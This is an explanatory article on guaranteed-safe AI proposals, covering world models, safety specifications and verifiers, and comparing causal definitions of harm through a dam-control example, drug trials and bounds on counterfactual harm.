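# Formal predicates for harm and non-interference in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

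## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals state and check a safety claim

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The developer describes mathematically the world the system will act in and writes down a condition on what the system may do to that world. A checking procedure then has to show that the system meets the condition, or breaks it only with some small stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family.

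AI developers mostly rely on testing. An evaluation puts a finite list of questions to an AI model, samples the answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects that a clean result gives little confidence about requests outside the list, and that users can build the model into larger programs that no evaluator tried. He wants a stronger statement, that for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some number p. Sampling alone cannot establish this. It requires a proof or something close to one, and a proof about the physical world has to start from a mathematical model of it.

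Extrapolating from tests can be unreliable, as with driverless cars. If a car covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on roads like those in the test. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the figure may then no longer hold.

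A proof requires a precise claim, and "the system does no harm" is too vague for a computer to check. In logic, a *predicate* is a formally defined condition that is true or false of something, here a state of the world, a whole history, or a way of acting. Researchers have proposed predicates for "does no harm", "has few side effects" and "does not interfere", but they disagree about nearly all of them.

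### Origins

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft by David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), describes an early version of the approach. It gives separate components the jobs that a single neural network often does all at once. Some components learn how the world works and what people want, others use this to plan, and others act in real time. The proposal depends partly on a hypothesis about predicates, which holds that there is some set of features of the world's course, understandable to people, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes it very likely that humanity survives. Dalrymple is betting that a list of prohibitions will be enough for now, without a full theory of human values. He compares such a list to law, where he thinks increasingly formal bright lines have done much to reduce bad things overall.

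A commenter on the draft condensed the plan into a single statement to prove, that with fairly high probability in every world model under consideration, a policy puts two strawberries, identical cell by cell, on a plate "and has no other high-level effect". The clause about other effects is in brackets in the original, but it is at least as hard to write down as the part about strawberries.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program travels with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The paper extends this idea to machines through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before a drone flies or a laboratory machine synthesises DNA. Checking a proof requires no trust in whoever found it, so even a hostile AI could supply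 one. The paper offers less on harm itself. It defers requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begins with targets that are much easier to specify, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials.

Tegmark and Omohundro then co-wrote the joint paper of May 2024 with Dalrymple and fourteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joseph Halpern. The group aimed to name what several existing lines of work had in common. They do not claim to have invented the design they describe, and they trace its three parts as far back as a 1961 problem-solving program by Newell and Simon.

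### The three components

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that shows how far the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. It produces a *certificate*, which is evidence that others can check, such as a proof or a sound bound on a probability.

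Dalrymple and colleagues set a requirement for each component. The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee rather than an informal argument. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it need not describe everything else. Where it has to approximate, it should err on the side of caution. If the verifier can establish the guarantee while treating the AI as a black box, no one needs to understand the AI's internals.

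In an invented example, an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a village for one rainy season. The rain is heavy with probability 0.1 and light otherwise. The system can hold the water back, release it slowly, or release it fast. Holding it back is best for everyone in light rain, but in heavy rain the dam breaks and the village floods. Releasing it at either speed floods the low fields but keeps the village dry, in both heavy and light rain. Welfare runs from 0 to 1. The reservoir's level can only fall during the season.

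| Action | Rain | Does the village flood? | Villagers' welfare | Final reservoir level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | light (0.9) | no | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | heavy (0.1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Slow release | light or heavy | no | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fast release | light or heavy | no | 0.8 | 0 |

### The formal version

Dalrymple and colleagues restate their definition in symbols in an appendix. A is the set of actions, S is the set of world states, O is the set of observations, and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over a set X.

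A *policy* takes everything the system has observed and done so far, together with its latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over what to do next:

π : (O × A)∗ × O → Δ(A)

A *world model* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The letter P stands for "set of":

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

A *specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model, where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models:

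ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

A *verifier* for ψ computes or estimates that number. Since the exact value may be out of reach, it returns a set of candidate values, for instance an interval:

V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

A guaranteed-safe AI system then consists of π, m, ψ and V, where the verifier's output for π and m falls in a permissible range. For the dam, ψ could be the probability that the village stays dry, and the permissible range could be from 0.99 to 1.

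The world model returns a set of distributions to allow for *Knightian uncertainty*, where there is no good basis for choosing a single probability. If forecasters could only place the chance of heavy rain between 0.05 and 0.15, the model would return a distribution for each value in that range. The definition leaves open how ψ should reduce this set to one number. The cautious choice is to use the worst case, which for holding is a flood probability of 0.15. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists a range of ways a person might act, and the verifier must check that the specification is met for each of them.

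Because a specification's value cannot exceed 1, a powerful system can satisfy it completely and then has no incentive to push the value higher. The reward functions that AI researchers usually work with lack this ceiling, although a reward function with upper and lower limits is a special case of a specification. Specifications can also include comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, which reward functions typically cannot express.

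The appendix allows verifiers that never finish and simply keep improving their estimate. (The footnote on this prints the set inclusion the wrong way round, so that the estimate would widen with time. The words around it make the intention clear.)

### Why outputs are not enough

Some useful conditions do not need a world model, which is the hardest part to build and to trust. Dalrymple's example is adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input do not make the output wrong. This is a property of the AI system alone and involves no facts about the outside world.

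Harm is different because it depends on outcomes. The dam controller outputs one of three commands, and no condition on the commands alone refers to a village. An engineer could prevent a dam break by forbidding "hold" outright, but her reason would be that holding in heavy rain breaks the dam. That belief is also a world model, and nobody can audit it while it is only in her head. Dalrymple and colleagues describe adding a world model as a step from input-output relations to input-outcome relations. A world model also lets a specification refer to things that no sensor records, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome if asked.

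The drawback is that every certificate holds only relative to the model. A proof that the village stays dry applies to the modeled village, and the real one could still flood if the model is wrong.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Determining whether the controller *caused* a flood requires a causal model, whereas a table of probabilities is enough to predict one. Dalrymple and colleagues introduce a causal model as a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Factors outside the model determine the *exogenous* variables. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that gives its value from the variables whose arrows point to it. In the dam example, Rain is exogenous, and the controller's policy determines Action. Flood is "yes" exactly when Action is "hold" and Rain is "heavy". The equations for Welfare and Level come from the table.

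An *intervention* sets a variable by hand. Everything upstream stays the same, and the equations give new values for everything downstream. This differs from looking up past cases. If earlier operators opened the gates whenever they saw a storm coming, releases would coincide with heavy rain in the records, and someone might wrongly conclude that releases are dangerous. Setting Action to "slow release" in the causal model correctly leaves the probability of heavy rain at 0.1.

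A *counterfactual* is an intervention on a particular history. For example, in one season the controller held, the rain was heavy and the village flooded. If we keep the heavy rain but change the action to slow release, the equations give a dry village and welfare of 0.8 instead of 0. So holding rather than releasing slowly caused the flood. The paper's working definition of cause is contrastive in this way: A rather than A′ causes B rather than B′ if, had A′ happened, B′ would have happened. The paper notes that the full definition of causation is more complicated, but uses this simple one, plus a default level of welfare, to sketch a causal definition of harm.

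### Probability, time and one formula read aloud

Safety conditions usually concern a stretch of time, and for these Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other things, a language called probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. It starts from plain facts about a state, such as "the village is under water". Temporal operators turn these into claims about a whole course of events: F means "at some point", G means "at every point", and U means that one thing holds until another does. A probability operator then limits how likely such a course may be. The simplest predicate for the dam comes out as

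P≤0.01 [ F flood ]

or, in words, "the probability that the village floods at some point is at most 0.01". Formulas can nest. An engineer might also require that on every day of the season the chance of a flood within the next three days stay below one in a thousand.

A PCTL formula like this one describes what happens under a given policy. It has no means of comparing that with what would have happened under a different one, and ordinary talk of harm seems to need such a comparison. Dalrymple therefore wants a richer language, with counterfactual questions as an extra ingredient, and he gives a sample specification:

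E over ω ∼ Ω of ( ∃ v : V, Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Read aloud, it goes like this. Draw all the unknowns ω, the weather included, from their distribution Ω. Run the world model on them with the AI controller in charge. Now run it again on the very same unknowns with a controller that does nothing. The probability that somebody comes to harm in the first run who would have escaped it in the second must be below one in ten thousand. (The E stands for an expected value, and the expected value of a statement that counts as 1 when true and 0 when false is just its probability.)

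The comparison is counterfactual because both runs share the same ω. The formula still needs definitions of the predicate "Harmed" and of "DoNothing". For a dam, the meaning of "DoNothing" is far from obvious, because keeping the gates shut is as much a decision as opening them.

### Checking the flood predicate

The flood predicate has neither gap, so a verifier can check it directly. Under "hold", the village floods exactly when the rain is heavy. The probability of a flood is therefore 0.1, ten times the limit, so holding fails. Under either release, the probability is 0, so both pass. The table is the certificate, and anyone can check it in a few seconds.

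Holding has the higher average welfare, at 0.9 against 0.8, so a controller that maximised expected welfare would hold every season and flood the village in about one season in ten. The predicate rules out that policy but still allows gambling, because a policy may return a distribution over actions. A controller that holds with probability 0.1 and otherwise releases slowly has a flood probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, just within the limit, and an average welfare of 0.81. A system that maximised welfare subject to the predicate would choose this lottery over always releasing slowly, so whoever sets a threshold should expect a capable optimiser to take as much risk as it permits.

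With real systems, checking takes the most work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and the lower levels are various kinds of testing. A Level 8 verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the true probability of failure within the world model, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They want Level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. They also think Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because even if people cannot read the proof, they can read the program that checks it, which needs only a few hundred lines.

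*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. AI may itself make proofs much easier to find. Ammann plans for this in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of Dalrymple's thesis. She points out that as proof search scales up, people will have to place their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and will need to understand and audit both carefully. If she is right, better provers make the choice of predicate matter more.

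### Eight levels of specification

The flood predicate is easy to check because it leaves out so much, including the fields that both releases put under water. It also does not distinguish slow release from fast release, although one of them empties the reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would bring if implemented successfully. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the dam.

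| Level | Kind of specification | For the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller runs with no written condition |
| 1 | A pool of human judges goes by intuition and preference | Engineers and villagers look over its plans |
| 2 | Natural-language text, with a black-box AI as interpreter | "Do not endanger the village", and a language model decides what that covers |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited, tractable properties | The probability that the village floods is at most 0.01 |
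| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | The same formula, with a network that recognises flooding from camera images |
| 5 | Many parts, which AI composes and people audit one by one | Separate conditions for houses, fields, roads and fish |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive safety properties | A definition of harm to anyone in the valley |
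| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | No one knows how to write it |

The levels are ordered by how much success would achieve, and difficulty mostly rises with them. Engineers routinely write Level 3 conditions for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software. A general predicate for harm belongs at Level 6. Level 4 is less of a shortcut than it appears, because the proof can't catch errors in the network that recognises floods. The verifier takes the network's output as the meaning of "flood".

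Most of the difficulty in specifying harm comes from proxies. It is often easy to find a measurable quantity that correlates with harm in normal circumstances, but the correlation may break down once a system optimises against that quantity (Goodhart's law). A specification for a strong planner therefore has to be far more accurate than one for a weak planner. Harm also has borderline cases, where people will disagree about whether someone has been harmed. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who takes it. Requiring only that the chatbot give no advice it believes to be harmful would help if anyone could reliably read beliefs out of a neural network.

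Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways around the difficulty of writing a formal safety condition. One is to learn the condition from data about human choices, but most such data are compatible with more than one reward function, however much is collected, and the learned result is hard to interpret. Another is to specify safety for the whole system instead of for each part. For example, engineers can define safety for a driverless car without defining what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. A third is to use a conservative predicate, which is sufficient for safety but also forbids much safe behaviour. The paper's example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world, which would be useless for a dam controller because its job is to move water.

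The remaining option is to write the definition of harm by hand, which the paper calls challenging but perhaps still feasible. The dam is a hard case for this approach because every available action floods someone's land or home in at least some weather.

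## Harm as an effect in a causal model

Both releases in the dam example flood the low fields, and whether that harms anyone seems to depend on what would have happened otherwise. Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely discussed definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had the agent not done it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

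A causal model gives an answer to how a person would have fared otherwise, which nobody can observe. Two papers use causal models to express harm as formulas. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) stays close to the comparative account and compares what happened with the result of a default *action*. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of *welfare* instead. This difference can reverse the verdict on the dam.

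### Expected counterfactual harm

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so an agent that looks only at survival rates cannot tell them apart. Richens and colleagues, who give this example, say doctors still favour the mild drug, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway.

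Their formula captures this preference. Let a be the action taken, y the outcome, ā the default action and U the person's utility. Leaving out background facts such as the patient's medical history, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ over y\* of P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

Here Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and y\* runs over its possible values. The probability is conditional on what actually happened, because a patient's death is evidence about her constitution. The max keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit.

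To apply the formula to the drugs, Richens and colleagues give patients three independent traits. Half are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to the mild drug, and 20% are allergic to the strong one. The strong drug harms only patients who are both allergic and robust, because it kills them and they would have lived without treatment. Its expected harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Robust patients always survive the mild drug, so its expected harm is 0.

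Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default action's expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for the same amount of extra benefit. To change this, they have the agent maximise U − λh, which penalises harm h in proportion to the agent's *harm aversion* λ. Such an agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

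In the dam example, holding is the default. In light rain, slow release gives welfare of 0.8 where holding would have given 1, so its expected harm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In heavy rain, it gives 0.8 where holding would have given 0, so its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Expected benefit minus expected harm is −0.10, which equals the average welfare of slow release (0.8) minus that of holding (0.9).

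Holding has zero harm on this baseline, even in the season when it floods the village, because nobody ends up worse off than under holding. If slow release is the default, the numbers swap, and holding has an expected harm of 0.08 and an expected benefit of 0.18. A harm-averse controller that takes holding as its default will hold at every positive λ. With slow release as the default, it stops holding once λ exceeds 1.25. Davidad's sample specification, which compares the AI controller with one that does nothing, has the same weakness. If doing nothing means leaving the gates shut, a controller that always holds passes with a perfect score. (Inaction baselines cause similar trouble for measures of side effects.)

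Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and hand back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the free $10, however cautious it is, and above a modest level of caution it cancels the investment. It can't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, but it can still take large risks. The paper's appendix shows that it multiplies her investment by 20 for any λ below about 11.9.

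### Objectives that score only outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that there are environments where a developer cannot avoid counterfactuals by training an agent on feedback that already penalises harmful choices. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some score J that depends on the action, the context and the outcome. Factual objectives include expected utility, cost functions, the rewards of reinforcement learning and reward models learned from human feedback. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

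Their theorem concerns a default action and two others, and assumes that each action's best outcome is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other action. Under this assumption, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a policy that maximises the objective strictly harmful. This remains true even if the agent retrains in the changed environment.

The proof uses pairs of worlds that look the same in the data. Suppose half of all patients survive untreated, half survive on drug A and half survive on drug B, and a doctor must choose between A and B. Survival on B is independent of whether the patient would have survived untreated, so a quarter of all patients would have lived untreated but die on B, which gives B a harm of 0.25. In the first world, A changes no patient's outcome and its harm is 0. In the second, A kills everyone who would have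 lived untreated and saves everyone else, so its harm is 0.5. The survival rates are identical in both worlds, so any factual objective gives each drug the same score in both, and a doctor who follows it must choose the same drug in both. Choosing A is needlessly harmful in the second world, and choosing B is needlessly harmful in the first.

The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not how likely it is. The difficulty also extends beyond factual objectives. An agent that maximises U − λh is never strictly harmful if it has the correct causal model, but if it had to learn that model from outcome data, it could not tell these two worlds apart either. Richens and colleagues assume that the model is known, which they accept is unlikely in complex domains. So the theorem is mostly about information, because avoiding harm in their sense requires knowledge of mechanisms that changing the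 objective does not provide.

### A drug-dose calculation

Richens and colleagues apply their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They calculate harm within a dose-response model that an earlier meta-analysis fitted to published randomised trials. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's score on a standard symptom scale. The model is a smooth curve of that improvement against daily dose, with random variation in how strongly people respond. The default action is a dose of zero.

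The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without harm aversion and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of the curve, giving up 0.2% of the expected improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it.

These percentages are less impressive in absolute terms. With the parameters printed in the paper, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, so it takes a harm aversion of 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The harm figure also depends on an untestable assumption that part of the variation between patients is noise that would have been the same at any dose, and so cancels out when doses are compared. If that noise were independent at each dose, the expected harm would be larger but the trial data would look the same.

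The same model shows how a factual objective can go wrong. An agent that penalises variance picks lower and less harmful doses in the original model, because variance rises with the dose. Richens and colleagues then add a new source of variation that is largest in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. With this change, the agent picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one that maximises expected utility.

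### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to making harm depend on a default action. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medication, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original illness. The obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did, so there is no harm relative to the default. Yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident.

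They replace the default action with a *default utility* d, a level of welfare that counts as normal in the context. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- There is an alternative action such that the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Without the second condition, too many cases would count as harm. Some diseases can be relieved only temporarily, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health. It would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed the patient when nothing better was possible.

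"Caused" has a technical meaning here, from Halpern's earlier work. The flood example above used *but-for* causation, in which an action is a cause if a different action would have changed the outcome. Halpern's definition also allows the modeller to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the action. If the outcome then changes, the action counts as a cause.

The joint paper on guaranteed-safe AI adapts this definition, using the but-for test. It presents the adapted definition as a starting point, with which a safety specification could limit harm and a verifier could check that limit, but acknowledges that the definition would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

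Suppose the default utility for the dam is 0.9. Slow release gives 0.8, which is below the default. It harms the villagers in light rain, when holding would have given 1, but not in heavy rain, when no other action would have done better. Slow release therefore harms with probability 0.9. Holding does no harm in light rain, because it gives 1, which is above the default. It does harm in heavy rain, because it gives 0 when slow release would have given 0.8. Holding therefore harms with probability 0.1.

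If the default utility is 0.75, slow release never harms anyone, because its utility is 0.8 in all weather. The probability that holding causes harm is still 0.1. A specification that limited the probability of harm to 0.01 would allow both releases at this default, but no action at a default of 0.9. Who should set the default is a separate problem.

### Pre-emption

In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On the counterfactual comparative account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues give a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

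Their definition handles such cases by holding some variables fixed at their actual values. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

Richens and colleagues use *path-specific harm*, which counts only effects along chosen paths in the causal model. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice directly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since nobody has explained how to choose the paths.

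Richens and colleagues answer that the choice of paths depends on the question being asked. They compare two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but some philosophers deny that Alice did. Since the two models differ only in their labels, a formula that used only the model would have to give both stories the same verdict. Path-specific harm matches the judgment that the thief harmed Bob, and total harm matches the judgment that Alice did not. A modeller could also separate the stories by setting a higher default utility for the robbery. Either way, a person has to choose the paths or the default, because the causal structure does not determine them.

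Holding variables fixed can also lead a definition to count an act as harmful when it seems not to be. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had attempted a rescue. A second kills the soldier because the officer stayed put. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved him. The officer therefore harmed him under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Richens and colleagues regard this as a false positive.

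### Omissions and failures to benefit

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman harms him under a plain reading of the comparative account. Intuitively, though, Batman has only failed to benefit him.

Both groups fix this with their defaults. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at having no clubs, so Robin does not fall below it when Batman keeps them. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action. Both can also explain why some omissions do harm. If Robin is a loyal caddy who has received new clubs every season, a higher default utility seems right, and Batman then harms him by keeping the clubs. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who neglects a patient with a passer-by who has no duty of care. The doctor's default is to give the standard treatment and the passer-by's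 is to do nothing, so only the doctor harms the patient.

Richens and colleagues argue that a default utility breaks down when two people affect the same outcome. Alice keeps a golf club that she had no obligation to give to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's welfare after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he would have been better off if she had given him the club. A default action avoids this because it can be set separately for each person.

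The default-action approach can also handle the case of the allergic patient. Richens and colleagues say that the default is only a point of comparison, and that calling an action the default does not imply that it is blameless. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, the right comparison is with no treatment. This is a fair reply, but it means a safety specification has to state the comparison in advance. Otherwise, a dam operator whose manual says "hold" could choose holding as the baseline and report no harm after a flood.

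### Preventing something worse

An autonomous car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its built-in standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car swerves into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision with the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues set his utility at 1 for escaping unhurt, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the car, and they take escaping unhurt as the default.

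On their definition, the swerve harmed Bob because, if we hold fixed that he did not hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. They therefore define *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have left him worse off. Going straight on would have been worse, so the swerve did not strictly harm him. This result depends on which actions the modeller lists. Bob disagrees with it because he thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the list makes the swerve strictly harmful.

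The dam example has a similar ambiguity. The 0.9 probability of harm from slow release assumes that welfare depends directly on the action and the rain. A modeller could instead make welfare depend on the action and on whether the village floods. In heavy rain, she could then keep the village dry in the model, change the action from slow release to holding, and get a welfare of 1. Slow release would then harm the villagers in heavy rain too, raising the probability of harm to 1. Beckers and colleagues guard against this by combining everything that makes up the outcome into one variable and forbidding interventions on its parts. A verifier using their definition would have to check that the world model follows this rule.

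### Amounts of harm

A yes-or-no definition treats a wet field and a drowned village alike. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore measure how much harm an action does. If the action rather than some alternative caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

This is how far the actual utility u(o) falls below the default or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower. The action's harm is the largest such shortfall over all alternatives. For the dam with a default of 0.9, slow release in light rain does 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 of harm, or 0.09 on average over the weather. Holding in heavy rain does 0.8 of harm, or 0.08 on average. The two actions now have almost the same average harm, although slow release harms people nine times as often.

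| Measure | Hold | Slow release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected counterfactual harm, default action "hold" | 0 | 0.18 |
| Expected counterfactual harm, default action "slow release" | 0.08 | 0 |
| Probability of causing harm, default utility 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of causing harm, default utility 0.75 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected amount of harm caused, default utility 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Expected amount of harm caused, default utility 0.75 | 0.075 | 0 |

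The two groups also disagree about how many patients each drug harms. *Quantifying Harm* puts the figure at 16% for the mild drug and 20% for the strong drug, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues. The 16% matches the share of patients who die on the mild drug but would have survived on the strong one (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). The 20% matches the share the strong drug kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, as in the pre-emption cases. Richens and colleagues object that medicine does not normally call a drug harmful because another drug would have worked better for a particular patient, and they would call it less beneficial instead. On this point their usage seems closer to how doctors talk.

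Adding up harm across people raises further problems. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently if one picked its victims at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. People also tend to find it worse to harm one known person with certainty than to spread the same expected harm thinly over many. Heidari and colleagues propose applying a weighting function to each person's probability of harm before adding. This fits some government policies, but Beckers and colleagues point out that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, so no single weighting fits every case. These questions don't show up in the dam example's single welfare figure because both releases always flood the same fields.

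Deciding whether harm occurred under the definition of Beckers and colleagues is also computationally intractable in general, since it may involve checking every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. They expect practical models to be small enough for a complete search. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

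### What a trial can reveal

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, as do half of the untreated patients. The average effect on survival is zero. Patients fall into four types, according to whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. Let q be the share the treatment kills, meaning those who would live untreated but die if treated.

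| Type of patient | Untreated | Treated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | lives | lives | 0.5 − q |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0.5 − q |
| Saved by the treatment | dies | lives | q |
| Killed by the treatment | lives | dies | q |

The half who would survive untreated are those who would live either way and those whom the treatment would kill. The half who would survive with treatment are those who would live either way and those whom it would save. So the treatment kills as many as it saves, and q can be anything from 0, where the treatment changes nobody's outcome, to 0.5, where it reverses every patient's outcome. A larger trial would not help, because each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

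The general bounds follow in the same way. Write 1 for survival and 0 for death, Y₀ for the outcome without treatment and Y₁ for the outcome with it. The share killed cannot exceed the share who survive untreated, or the share who die when treated. It also has to be at least the fall in the survival rate, if there is one, because people whom the treatment saves can only offset deaths that it causes:

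max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)} ≤ P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}

Both limits are *sharp*, meaning that for each limit, some causal model consistent with the trial reaches it. Richens and colleagues credit the upper limit to a 2000 paper by Tian and Pearl.

Information recorded about patients before treatment can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives sharp bounds that use all of this information, along with statistical methods for estimating the bounds. As an extreme example, suppose a blood test divides patients into two equal groups. Everyone in the first group lives if untreated and dies if treated, and the reverse is true in the second. The upper and lower bounds would then be equal within each group, showing that the treatment kills half of all patients.

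Data on what people choose for themselves can also help. Mueller and Pearl considered an analyst who has both a randomised experiment and records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take a treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) uses their example to distinguish two tests. An *interventionist* analysis detects harm if the death rate is higher with the treatment than without it. A *counterfactual* analysis detects harm if the data imply that the treatment kills some people, meaning that the sharp lower bound on the proportion it kills is above zero.

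An invented case shows how the counterfactual test can detect harm that the interventionist test misses. Half of the patients in each arm of the trial again survive. Outside the trial, half of all patients take the drug, half refuse it, and all of them die. If the trial drew on the same population, the half who survive on the drug in the trial must be people who would refuse it, since everyone who takes it by choice dies. Likewise, the half who survive without it must be people who would take it. The drug therefore kills exactly the people who choose it, half of the population, although its average effect is zero.

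The problem doesn't arise in the dam example because a release gives the same welfare in all weather. When one of the two actions has a certain result, outcome data for the other are enough to calculate the harm. With most medicines, and most things an AI system might do to people, both options have uncertain results.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper bound on harm instead of harm itself. This is cautious, since the true harm cannot be larger. But a trial would give identical bounds for the two drugs in their example. Half of patients survive untreated and 20% die on either drug, so the share of all patients who die on a given drug but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. An agent that used the upper bound would therefore penalise the mild drug as heavily as the strong one. To prefer the mild drug, as doctors do,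 it would need information about how the drugs work.

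## Harm as an event whose probability is bounded

Both causal definitions of harm need the right causal model, and the drug trials show that the same data can fit several models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from that uncertainty and leave the definition of harm open. They treat harm as an event H that either happens (H = 1) or does not (H = 0). The system keeps a collection of candidate world models, or *theories*, each of which gives a probability of H for every action in every situation. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. The goal is for the system to compute an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before it takes effect, blocks the action if this bound exceeds a threshold.

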